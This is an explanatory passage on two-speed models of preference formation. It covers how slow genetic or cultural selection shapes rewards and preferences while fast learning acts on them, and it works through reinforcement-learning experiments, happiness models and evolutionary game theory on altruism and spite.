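# Two-speed models of preference formation: slow selection of preferences, fast learning from them

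## Where preferences come from, and the idea of two speeds

In a two-speed model of preference formation, genetic or cultural selection slowly shapes what individuals want, while learning within a lifetime quickly shapes what they do to get it. Economists, biologists and computer scientists build such models to explain preferences as well as the choices that follow from them.

Two-speed models fill a gap in a much larger family of theories, which start with a ranking of outcomes and derive behaviour from it. In economics, a modeller gives a person a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), a budget and some beliefs, then derives what the person will buy. In reinforcement learning, the study of learners that improve by trial and error, the modeller writes a reward function, which attaches a number to each situation, and an algorithm adjusts behaviour to increase the total. Singh,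 Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that the learning algorithms run in the same way whatever the source of the reward, provided its size is bounded. They count this as a strength, because one framework covers hunger, electrical stimulation of the brain and addictive drugs, but also as a weakness, because it postpones the question of why an animal finds any particular thing rewarding.

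Some economists have defended not studying where preferences come from. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Milton Friedman, who described a division of labour in which psychologists study how wants form and economists work out what follows from any given set of wants. Albert and Hahnel reply that comparing people's welfare under different economic systems depends largely on knowing how preferences form. Taking preferences as given is also difficult in practice. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, note that small changes in the order of the assumed payoffs can change a model's results dramatically, while the modeller usually has little basis for choosing those payoffs.

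### Preferences as something to explain

In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) traces the habit of taking wants as given to Thomas Hobbes, who invited his readers to imagine men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. This fiction simplifies the theorist's work, but if a policy or a market changes what people want, an economist who holds wants fixed will mispredict its effects and have no coherent way to evaluate them. Economists call the alternative endogenous preference formation, in which causes inside the model, such as institutions, experience or other people, shape preferences.

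Bowles defines preferences broadly as reasons for behaviour, meaning anything about a person, other than beliefs and capacities, that accounts for their actions in a given situation. These include values, habits, addictions and ways of construing the situation. Most two-speed models need only a narrower definition, in which a preference is a disposition to rank or choose some outcomes over others. Bowles also offers a useful test for telling a changed preference from a changed incentive. Someone who works harder because the pay has gone up is responding to a new incentive. If they keep working hard in a later job where effort earns nothing extra, the first job has changed their preferences.

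Few findings clearly pass that test. Bowles lists five ways institutions might alter preferences, including the framing of choices, the tasks people perform at work and the way children and newcomers pick up values. He concedes that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) later reported an experiment in which people were less socially minded in more anonymous settings. Market competition also reduced their concern for others, partly by encouraging opportunism and partly through the market institution itself. By Bowles's test, these effects are changes in preferences only if they lasted outside the laboratory. Theorists have also modelled the idea formally. In the model in *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, attitudes towards risk depend on people's exposure to market risks.

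### Three anomalies

The simplest reward theory equates a person's reward with that person's own material payoff. Three familiar kinds of conduct do not fit it.

People pay to help others. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known experiment on this by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Each participant could invest tokens in a common good. The group did best if everyone invested everything, but each individual did better by holding back, a conflict known as a social dilemma. Participants then learned what the others had contributed and could spend their own money to punish free riders, which they did. A selfish player might punish to raise later contributions, so the punishment is hardest to explain by self-interest when players will not meet again.

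People also take on necessary work that brings them little reward, such as cleaning an irrigation channel. Yaman and colleagues describe a problem in which everyone would prefer that someone else take a critical but unrewarding role, but if everyone acts on that preference, the role stays empty and the group suffers. Learners who try the available roles and keep the most rewarding one will not settle on the least rewarding, so this kind of learning alone does not explain why people do such work.

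People come to like what they have often encountered or done. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) explain in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that this is a problem for a theory in which preferences cause behaviour, because here behaviour seems to cause the preference.

A theorist can account for all of this by adding terms to the utility function, such as a taste for punishing cheats, a sense of duty, or a fondness for whatever is familiar. The predictions are then correct, but the theorist has assumed each added taste without explaining where it came from.

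### The two-speed answer

Two-speed models keep the idea that individuals pursue a reward, and add an account of how they came to have it. **Reward** is the internal quantity that a learner adjusts its behaviour to increase. **Preference** has the meaning given above, and the models represent it by a reward or utility function. The **fast process** is learning, or any other adjustment of behaviour, while preferences stay fixed or nearly so. The **slow process** is genetic or cultural selection that changes the preferences or payoffs that guide the fast process. **Fitness** is the quantity that determines which preferences or norms spread in the slow process, and it need not equal reward.

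Formally, this is one problem nested inside another. Let r be a reward function, b(r) the behaviour a learner arrives at under r, and F the fitness of that behaviour.

- Fast: hold r fixed and learn until behaviour reaches b(r).
- Slow: change r in the direction that raises F(b(r)).

Fitness F appears only in the slow step. The learner pursues the reward r and may have no information about F. Selection cannot act on r directly, because r affects fitness only through the behaviour it produces. Learning therefore has to run for a full period before one candidate reward can prove better than another.

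Singh, Lewis and colleagues give a more exact version in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. For a given learner, the best reward function maximises expected fitness, F(h), where h is the full history of one lifetime. The expectation runs over the environments the learner might face and over chance within each life. If the candidates include a reward that copies fitness, the best candidate therefore does at least as well as the copy, and may do better. Singh and colleagues also propose that the slow search for a reward function captures what is constant across environments, while learning captures what is particular to the current one.

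For example, suppose that two plants grow in every valley, a red berry and a root. One is sweet and yields 300 units of energy per hour of gathering, and the other is bitter and yields 100. The berry is the sweet one in half the valleys, and the root is the sweet one in the other half. Each forager has fifty hours, and energy stands in for fitness. Foragers who inherit a reward for sweetness, or for bitterness, spend five hours on each plant to learn how it tastes and the remaining forty on the one they like. Foragers who inherit a reward for red berries don't need to taste the plants first, so they spend all fifty hours on the berry.

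| Inherited reward r | Behaviour b(r) | Energy where the berry is sweet | Energy where the root is sweet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Tries both, then keeps to the sweet plant | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Red berries | Gathers berries from the first hour | 15,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Bitterness | Tries both, then keeps to the bitter plant | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Selection over many valleys favours the taste for sweetness, but this result depends on how much the valleys vary. Where the berry is sweet, an inherited liking for berries yields 1,000 units more, because learners lose that much by spending five hours on the bitter root. The inherited liking would do better overall if the berry were the sweet plant in more than nine valleys out of ten. Learning is better when places differ in ways that can't be built into an inherited liking.

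A reward for fitness itself would come too late to help the forager choose between two plants, because surviving children arrive years afterwards, whereas sweetness arrives with the first bite. Singh, Lewis and Barto argue more generally that evolved rewards turn distant pressures on fitness into immediate pressures on behaviour. But these rewards can stop matching fitness when the environment changes. If the same forager moves to a town with cheap sugar, it will learn just as efficiently to eat in a way that shortens its life.

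The example also shows that the word "preference" can refer to something learned as well as something selected. After a month in a berry valley, the forager ranks berries above roots. The forager learned this ranking rather than inheriting it, and would lose it if the berries stopped being sweet. Psychologists make the same distinction between primary rewards, which are rewarding because of evolution, and secondary rewards, which become rewarding by predicting a primary one and stop being rewarding when the prediction fails. Explaining why the forager likes berries therefore requires knowing both what the forager learned in this valley and what selection favored in the valleys where its ancestors lived.

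Selection stabilizes some inherited tastes more than others. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates birth and death among learners. In its simulations, the rewards for less important foods were more unstable than those for normal foods, and evolution stopped when food was too plentiful. A taste that has little effect on survival can drift, so a two-speed model explains tastes for staple foods better than tastes for minor ones.

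### Genes and culture as the slow process

A liking for sweetness is easy to attribute to genes. Bowles quotes the psychologists Clark McCauley, Paul Rozin and Barry Schwartz, who say that humans are born liking sweet tastes and disliking pain and bitter tastes. They also say that people acquire almost all their adult likes and dislikes, presumably from their culture. Bowles allows that institutions that lasted for most of human existence could have changed the distribution of genes, but he expects the larger effects of economic life on preferences to come through cultural transmission.

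In cultural selection, people copy traits from their parents, from teachers and other elders, and from their own generation. A trait spreads when people who have it are copied more often than people who don't. Bowles illustrates this with Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby's study of a Mexican village. They concluded that people whose character made them misfits under traditional conditions could prosper once the economy changed. Some then became leaders with power over laws and schools, through which they could influence the character of the next generation.

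Here fitness means the number of copies, and copies need not follow material success. In Bowles's own model a population carries one of two traits, x or y. The copying of each depends partly on what it earns and partly on conformity, the tendency to adopt whatever is common. Let p be the share of people with trait x, k the share at which conformity favours neither trait, σ the strength of the conformist pull, and α the weight of conformity as against payoffs. The mix of traits stops changing when

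ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = payoff to y − payoff to x

When α = k = 0.5 and σ = 1, the population can be in equilibrium with 80 per cent holding trait x, even though x earns 0.3 less than y. This equilibrium is stable if y's advantage grows faster than the conformist pull as x becomes more common. A theorist who names culture as the slow process must therefore also specify what culture selects for. In Yaman and colleagues' model, it selects for the average payoff of the whole group, minus a penalty for complicated norms. The slow process changes individuals' payoffs through rewards and punishments from others, but doesn't change their self-interest.

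Leibo and colleagues (2024) cite the evolved rewards in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) and the evolved norms of Yaman and colleagues as two-speed repairs to reward theory. They question whether such repairs are worth the added complexity, although Joel Leibo helped develop both models.

Any answer to that doubt depends on what the slow process supplies, how slow it has to be, and what evidence there is for it. Candidates for what it supplies range from a basic sensory liking, such as a taste for sweetness, to a concern for other people's payoffs or a rule about whom to punish.

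Speed matters because b(r) has a clear meaning only if behaviour settles before r changes noticeably, an assumption known as timescale separation. Genetic evolution easily meets this condition when the learner is only finding out which plant is sweet, but cultural change may not. Bowles cites an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people a series of tasks and, in under four hours, changed their attitudes on matters as remote from the tasks as family and the individual's place in society. Such changes may fade by the next day, but if they last, some preferences change about as fast as people learn.

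Looking useful is not enough to show that a taste evolved, since a theorist can find a use for almost any taste after the fact. The evidence for curiosity is firmer. Singh and colleagues report that children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with food or comfort. They also report that the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without further pairing with such rewards, whereas a learned reward would fade. This makes it unlikely that curiosity is a by-product of hunger. Finding out what selection favoured in the past requires other methods, such as breeding animals for a trait and watching what else changes.

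## Choosing a reward for a single learner

The simplest two-speed models have one learner, no rivals and a set of possible rewards to choose from. Singh and colleagues treat the choice as a design problem with four parts:

- a distribution P of environments in which the learner might live;
- a learner A, whose algorithm and memory stay the same throughout;
- a set R of candidate reward functions, each of which turns features of what the learner has observed and done into a number;
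- a fitness function F, which gives a single score to the whole history h of a life.

The optimal reward r* is then

r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼<sub>e∼P</sub> 𝔼<sub>h∼⟨A(r), e⟩</sub> [F(h)]

The two 𝔼 symbols stand for averages over environments and over chance within each life. Because A appears in the formula, the answer is the best reward for one particular learner. A learner with a better memory might need a different reward.

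The benchmark is the fitness-based reward, which copies fitness. If fitness is the number of children, it gives one unit at each birth and nothing at other times. Singh and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether the optimal reward does better. They searched the candidate rewards directly rather than simulating mutation or inheritance, so their results concern which rewards selection would favour, not whether selection would find them.

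### Boxes of food

In the first experiment, the learner moves around a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms. There are boxes in two of the grid's four corners. Their positions are fixed during a life but can change in the next, so there are six possible environments. A closed box always contains food. When the learner opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. At each step, an open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing. Each meal adds one to fitness.

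The learner uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the learner's location. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of random exploration for each function. In the "constant" version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the "step" version, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing the learner did then could raise its fitness.

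In both versions, the best reward led to more meals than the best fitness-based reward. The values show where they differed:

| State of the learner and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
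| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best rewards make opening a box worthwhile, even though it adds nothing to fitness. In the step version, the learner therefore plays with the boxes during the half of its life without food, and it has learned the way to them by the time food appears. It also runs back and forth between the two boxes, which usually takes less time than waiting for one to close. The learner with the fitness-based reward mostly waits beside a single box. Too strong a taste for opening boxes does harm, because under some candidate rewards the learner kept both boxes open even more of the time but failed to stop and eat.

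The small penalty for hunger in the fitness-based columns also affects learning. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run. But the learner's estimates start close to zero, so a penalty makes untried actions look better than familiar ones, and the learner explores more. A fitness-based reward without the penalty did much worse, so two rewards can favour the same behaviour but differ greatly in how well the learner learns it.

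### Worms in corridors

The second experiment simulates a bird on a three-by-three grid arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can detect a worm only when they are on the same square.

This learner plans ahead using a model built from counts of what has followed each action in each situation. It takes whichever action the model predicts will bring the most reward. But the model includes only the bird's current observation, so it has no record of which corridors the bird has checked since its last meal. The bird would need that record to search efficiently.

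The candidate rewards had two parts:

r = β<sub>F</sub> · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β<sub>c</sub> · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is an **intrinsic reward**, one that the learner generates internally and adds to the payoff from the environment. It is zero for an action the bird has only just taken and approaches one for an action it has not taken for a long time. Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 sampled environments:

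| Reward | β<sub>F</sub> | β<sub>c</sub> | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

With the fitness-based reward, the bird ate about one worm in its life and did far worse than a bird moving at random. Its model predicts food where the bird has eaten before, but the next worm is always somewhere else, so the bird gets stuck. With the best reward, the model is just as inaccurate, but the bird keeps moving from corridor to corridor.

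The size of this gap is weak evidence of how much real animals might gain. Singh and colleagues included the intrinsic reward because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search only had to find its weight. The count c is also a kind of memory. The best reward gives the bird information about its past that its planning model lacks, which accounts for part of the improvement.

### Why fitness can be a poor reward

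A fitness-based reward fails in these experiments because the learner has too little time in the boxes experiment and too little memory in the corridors. Limited foresight has a similar effect. Suppose a forager can eat a nut now, for one unit of fitness, or plant it, for five units twenty steps later. If the forager discounts future reward by 10 per cent per step, planting is worth 5 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.6 to it, so it eats the nut. An extra reward of 0.5 for planting raises the total to 1.1, and the forager plants. A forager that discounts by only 1 per cent per step values planting at about 4.1 and needs no extra reward.

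The same reasoning suggests that the gap between the best reward and fitness should shrink as a learner becomes less limited. Singh and colleagues argue that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually lead to the best behaviour if the learner had enough time, a stable environment and an algorithm that could find that behaviour. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best to value only the number of their descendants, but without that understanding it helps to value eating and sex as well. Neither experiment varied the learner's limits, so the shrinking gap is a prediction from theory. Some of the gap may remain in any finite life, because fitness counts the learner's early mistakes as well as the behaviour it finally settles on.

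Computer scientists could already speed up learning with "shaping rewards", which leave the best long-run behaviour unchanged and lose their influence as the learner gains experience. Singh and colleagues explain why these would not be enough here. In the step version of the boxes experiment, a shaping reward would help only if it lasted until the food arrived. In the corridors, the bird gets stuck by doing what is best according to its model, so only a lasting change in the reward can help.

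### Why selection would supply goals

Economists have asked why natural selection would give individuals goals at all, when it could simply give them the right behaviour. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, answers with a bandit problem, in which an individual repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs follow unknown distributions. Like the inherited liking for red berries, an inherited instruction to choose a particular option works only where that option is good. Individuals whose utility reflects the expected number of offspring can adapt quickly to any set of distributions, including ones their ancestors never encountered, by using a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities.

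Robson's argument explains why individuals might have a utility function, but that function is based on offspring. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why people also care about food for its own sake. They answer that selection and the individual have different information. Food has reliably been good for survival over a long evolutionary history, and selection can build that fact into utility, but only the individual can find out where the food is today. Combining the two kinds of information can produce the best choice. One implication, listed in the slides for the paper, is that people will sacrifice offspring for other goods.

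*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) uses the same division of labour to explain why happiness seems to depend on comparisons. The 2005 draft describes a hunter-gatherer who looks at the surroundings, chooses a way to search for fruit, and then feels happiness V(y), which depends on the amount collected, y. Selection shapes V to make the harvest as large as possible, but the brain imposes two constraints. Happiness has a minimum and a maximum, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1. The hunter-gatherer also can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than a small amount, ε.

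Suppose the best route yields 100 fruits on average and another yields 99, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 200 fruits, the two routes differ in expected happiness by only 0.005. If happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 100 fruits, the chance of being happy is 50 per cent on the better route and about 42 per cent on the other, a difference of 0.08. A forager with ε = 0.01 can tell the routes apart only in the second case.

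Rayo and Becker prove that a jump of this kind is the best possible happiness function in their model. As ε approaches zero, the jump moves to the harvest the forager should expect from the best choice. If extreme happiness or unhappiness strains the body, the jump becomes a smooth S-shaped curve.

The expected harvest changes, so the jump has to move with it. When good and bad conditions persist from one period to the next, the best benchmark can be the forager's own previous harvest, and the forager becomes used to success. When everyone faces the same conditions, the benchmark is the average harvest of the forager's peers. With both kinds of variation, it becomes

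benchmark today = own harvest yesterday + peers' harvest today − peers' harvest yesterday

The last term leads to the unusual prediction that people also get used to the success of others. A neighbour who has always been richer should cause less unhappiness than one who has only recently become richer.

Happiness of this kind can guide choices well without making anyone happier in the long run. In the model, a forager who always chooses well is happy or unhappy only because of luck, and average happiness is the same in every period. A forager who understood this might sometimes gain by doing less today to lower tomorrow's benchmark. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may not notice how much they adapt. Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much utility they will experience from their choices, and Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced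 utilities*, argue that selection may favour such mistakes.

The survey evidence is less settled than the mathematics. Rayo and Becker cite studies in which, once people have met their basic needs, relative income affects reported happiness much more than absolute income does. Collins points out in *The evolution of happiness* that happiness may appear not to rise with national income partly because it is measured on a scale with a fixed top. Rayo and Becker's forager also doesn't have to learn, because it already knows the likely harvest from each choice. Their model therefore explains how selection might shape a reward for someone choosing between known options, while Singh and colleagues address the case of someone still finding out what the options are.

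### Simulating the slow process

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had already simulated both processes together to find out whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Each simulated organism had two neural networks. An inherited evaluation network scored how good the organism's situation was, and these scores served as the reward for training an action network, which selected its actions. Organisms whose evaluations led them to learn useful behaviour were more likely to survive and pass those evaluations on.

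Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to last until the end of the simulation than populations with either one alone. Unlike in the boxes and corridors, selection here had to find the reward through survival and inheritance. The review article *Learning and evolution* describes the general idea as turning sensory information into reinforcement signals that the individual generates for itself. An animal's senses provide a great deal of information, but very little of it directly indicates how well the animal is doing.

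Selection could also supply a motivation that changes over a lifetime. Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, built a system in which two learners have equal influence over each choice. One starts every life with no knowledge and learns from the rewards it receives. The other is a neural network trained over 500,000 lives to increase the total reward per life. In most experiments, this network has information about past actions but not about the rewards they produced. It influences each choice beforehand, whereas an intrinsic reward arrives afterwards and so can't prevent a dangerous first attempt.

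Each life consisted of 100 choices among ten options. Sandbrink and colleagues compared their system with two simpler rules. One chose at random half the time, and the other gave a bonus to options it had rarely tried.

| Task | Two-learner system | Random half the time | Bonus for rarely tried options |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs in each life | 87.7 | 59.9 | 72.9 |
| Same option always best | 999.9 | 532.7 | 908.2 |
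| 10% chance of new payoffs at each step | 47.0 | 20.0 | 43.0 |
| 20% chance of new payoffs at each step | 32.0 | 18.0 | 33.0 |
| 50% chance of new payoffs at each step | 12.0 | 17.0 | 7.8 |

When one option was always best, the trained network favoured it from the first choice, much as an innate fear or attraction would. When payoffs changed with each life, the network encouraged exploration at first and then a habit of choosing one option. Selection can therefore shape how motivation changes over a whole life, from early curiosity to later habit.

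The evidence for the system's advantage is mixed. For the task with new payoffs in each life, Sandbrink and colleagues report a standard error of 25.9 across five trained systems, which would mean the lead over either rule was not statistically significant. They also report test statistics of about 17, which would make the lead highly significant, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. When payoffs changed very often, choosing at random half the time worked better than the trained system. *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development*, a workshop version of the same research, defines motivation as independent of the rewards received during a life. The network's motivation in the tasks with changing payoffs does not fit that definition, because the network also received information about rewards in those tasks.

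### Whether animals carry such a reward

These models show that a slowly selected reward can help a limited learner, even when it differs from fitness. They don't show that animals have one, because selection could have solved the same problems in other ways. For example, the bird could have evolved a better memory for corridors instead of a taste for actions it hasn't taken recently. Sandbrink and colleagues expect that a network trained to make the choices by itself would do better than their two-learner system. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* similarly proposes that selection may have shaped several parts of people's decision making as well as their preferences.

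Good choices are also weak evidence of an internal reward. Robson shows that any rule that is optimal for every set of payoffs must behave as if it were following his utility function. An observer could therefore work out a utility function from an animal's choices even if nothing in the animal's brain calculates one. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, argues that Robson's evolutionary scenarios overlook important ideas from other evolutionary research, and that taking these ideas into account gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Sandbrink and colleagues add that if several kinds of motivation produce an animal's behaviour, the behaviour may not maximise any single quantity.

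The bird and the box-opener also live alone, so the best reward for each depends only on its surroundings and abilities. When individuals interact, the best reward for one can also depend on what the others want.

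## Preferences that evolve in games

Economists study how preferences evolve among interacting individuals with the **indirect evolutionary approach**, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games* (1992). Preferences determine how people play a game, and the material payoffs of the game determine which preferences spread:

1. Two individuals meet. Each has a utility function, which may differ from the material payoff.
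2. They settle on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither would want to move alone, given their own preferences.
3. Their actions produce material payoffs, which serve as fitness.
4. Preferences whose carriers earn more become more common.

In these models, players reach equilibrium quickly, while the mix of preferences changes slowly. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes such models as combining the "proximate" cause of behaviour, what people want, with its "ultimate" cause in selection.

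The bird in the corridors benefited from a reward that differed from fitness because it had a poor memory. The players in these games always find the best action for their preferences, but a preference that differs from fitness can still help them because it changes how the other players act.

Suppose a thief can take 3 of an owner's 10 units. The owner can then retaliate, in which case the thief loses 5 units and the owner loses 1 more without recovering anything. A selfish owner wouldn't retaliate, so a thief who knows this steals, and the owner is left with 7. A thief who knows that the owner enjoys revenge stays away, so this owner keeps all 10 units, 3 more than the selfish owner, and never has to retaliate. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) analyses this kind of preference, where people return harm even though it is too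 late to prevent the damage.

### A worked example

Altruism can pay in a similar way. The example below belongs to the family of games in which Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, compared the success of altruistic and selfish players. Let x be a player's own effort and y the partner's. The player's material payoff is

π(x, y) = x(1 + 0.5y − x)

Effort is costly, but it yields more when the partner also works hard. Each player maximises π(x, y) + a·π(y, x), which is their own payoff plus a times the partner's, so a = 0 is selfishness and a = 1 is equal concern for both.

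**The fast step.** Holding a fixed, the player's best effort satisfies

1 + 0.5y − 2x + 0.5ay = 0, which gives x = 0.5 + (1 + a)y/4

If both players have the same a, they both choose x = 2/(3 − a). Two selfish players (a = 0) choose 0.667 and earn 0.4444 each. Two players with a = 1/3 choose 0.75 and earn 0.4688 each. Two players with a = 1 choose 1 and earn 0.5 each, the most each can earn when both make the same choice.

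**The slow step.** Selection favours whichever a earns its carrier the most. Suppose the partner can tell how altruistic the player is and adjusts. If everyone else has altruism a, the partner's effort rises by s = (1 + a)/4 for each unit of effort the player adds. Once this response counts, the effort that earns the player the most satisfies

1 + 0.5y − 2x + 0.5sx = 0

The player's own preferences lead to the same effort when ay = sx. If everyone in the population is alike, x = y, so a = s = (1 + a)/4, which gives a = 1/3. When the population's a is below 1/3, slightly more altruistic players earn more than the rest, and when it is above 1/3, slightly less altruistic players do. A player with a = 1/3 does not need to anticipate the partner's reaction, because concern for the partner leads to the same effort as anticipating it would.

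A selfish newcomer who meets one of these altruists chooses 0.682, and the altruist, who can see what the newcomer is like, cuts back to 0.727. The table gives the payoff to the player named in each row:

| Player | Partner altruistic (a = 1/3) | Partner selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (a = 1/3) | 0.4688 | 0.4463 |
| Selfish | 0.4649 | 0.4444 |

When a selfish player meets an altruist, the selfish player earns more (0.4649 against 0.4463). But with either type of partner, an altruist earns more than a selfish player would. A rare selfish player among altruists earns 0.4649, while the altruists earn 0.4688 with each other, so selfishness does not spread.

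This depends on the partner cutting back. If the altruist keeps playing 0.75, the selfish player chooses 0.6875 and earns 0.4727, and selfishness spreads. The altruist might keep playing 0.75 because it can't tell who is selfish, or because it adjusts too slowly.

### When altruism pays and when spite does

In the example, more effort by one player makes effort more worthwhile for the other, so the efforts are strategic complements. Actions are substitutes when more from one player makes the other want to do less. Bester and Güth report in their 1994 working paper that the outcome depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes.

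The same calculation shows why. If k replaces 0.5 in the payoff, the stable weight is a = k/(2 − k). With k = −0.5, the weight is −0.2, so players would give up some of their own payoff to reduce their partner's. A spiteful player works harder than a selfish one would, and the partner responds by working less. A rare spiteful player earns 0.1607 in a population where everyone else is selfish and earns 0.16. Once everyone is spiteful, they all earn 0.1563. Selection on preferences can therefore leave a population worse off than when everyone was selfish.

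A recent model extends this to larger groups. In Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, n people contribute effort to something they all share, and people with successful preferences attract imitators. The weight on each other person's payoff at which selection no longer pushes in either direction is

λ = (α + c − 1) / (n(β − α) + α + c − 1)

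Here c measures how strongly the efforts complement each other, α how slowly the benefit levels off, and β how steeply the cost of effort rises. The weight is positive when one person's effort encourages others to contribute and negative when it discourages them. With α = 0.5, β = 2 and c = 1.5, the weight is 0.25 in a pair and 0.06 in a group of ten.

Cheikbossian and Peña also distinguish whether small changes lead a population towards a preference from whether that preference resists newcomers once everyone has it. A population may evolve towards a preference even though, once everyone shares it, people who differ slightly in either direction do better. The population then splits into groups with different preferences. Cheikbossian and Peña find that this can happen when contributions are easy to substitute for one another, which offers one explanation of why people facing the same incentives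 persistently contribute different amounts. Most earlier studies checked only whether an established preference could resist newcomers, not whether evolution would reach it.

### When players know each other's preferences

In the worked example, preferences varied only in the weight on the partner's payoff. The general theory allows any preference, which changes the result. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, consider a large population in which random pairs play a game with a finite number of actions. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. Possajennikov (2004), in *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games*, reaches a similar conclusion for games in which both players have the same options and payoffs. Only the outcome that gives them the most when they act alike can be stable. In the 2002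 version of this paper, players learn equilibrium strategies before the mix of preferences changes, which is the assumption of timescale separation.

By this standard, the altruists with a = 1/3 are not stable, because they earn 0.4688 when 0.5 is possible. Newcomers who are indifferent between all their actions can displace them, since any action is a best reply for these newcomers. With an altruist they can play 0.75, which keeps the altruist at 0.75 and earns them the usual 0.4688. With each other they can play 1 and earn 0.5. They never do worse than the altruists and sometimes do better, so they spread. The proof that stable outcomes must be efficient relies on newcomers like these, who act like everyone else when matched with incumbents but cooperate more fully among themselves.

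DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton find in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that Bester and Güth's altruist is no longer the only stable type once players can commit to an action. Players who always choose 0.75 earn as much among altruists as the altruists do, so selection doesn't remove them. If they become common, selfish players can exploit them and earn 0.4727, because the committed players never cut back. Penalising more complex ways of making decisions can restore the original prediction. The stable preference therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes.

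The efficiency result also leaves open whether a stable outcome exists. In *Cooperation and Competition*, Possajennikov simulated learning and evolution together in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When players could observe each other's preferences, those who reciprocated cooperation achieved it, but only temporarily. One possible reason is that while everyone cooperates, players who would cooperate with anybody do just as well as those who reciprocate, and can become common enough for selfish players to exploit.

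He also simulated the hawk-dove game, in which two players can fight over a resource or hold back. Only "hawkish" and selfish preferences survived, and the players never both held back, so knowing each other's preferences doesn't always make people kinder.

### When preferences are hidden

Possajennikov finds that if players can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which nobody could earn more by changing only their own action. Dekel and colleagues find the same, and add that every strict equilibrium, in which any such change would lower the player's payoff, is stable.

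The reasoning is simpler when people cannot observe each other's preferences. If people are not choosing the action that earns them the most given what others do, a newcomer who does choose it earns more. Nobody can tell that the newcomer is different, so nobody changes their behaviour in response. In the worked example, a selfish player among altruists earns 0.4727 against their 0.4688, so selfishness spreads. Each player who turns selfish gains by it, but as selfishness takes over, effort falls to 0.667 and everyone earns 0.4444, less than when all were altruists.

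The taste for revenge loses its advantage over selfishness in the same way when a thief can't tell which owners are vengeful. The thief can respond only to how common they are, and does better by stealing as long as fewer than 60 per cent of owners would retaliate. Below that level, vengeful owners end up with 6 units and selfish owners with 7. Above it, the thief stays away from everybody, so selfish owners benefit from the deterrence as much as vengeful owners do.

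Selection acts on preferences only through behaviour, so it does not favour a person who calculates that 0.667 is the most profitable effort over one who works at that level out of habit.

### Meeting people like oneself

The results for hidden preferences assume that people meet at random. But relatives, neighbours and members of the same religion often meet each other, and they are more likely than strangers to have inherited or copied the same preferences. Economists call this assortative matching. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that it can favour a partly moral preference even when nobody can observe anyone else's. Their utility function is

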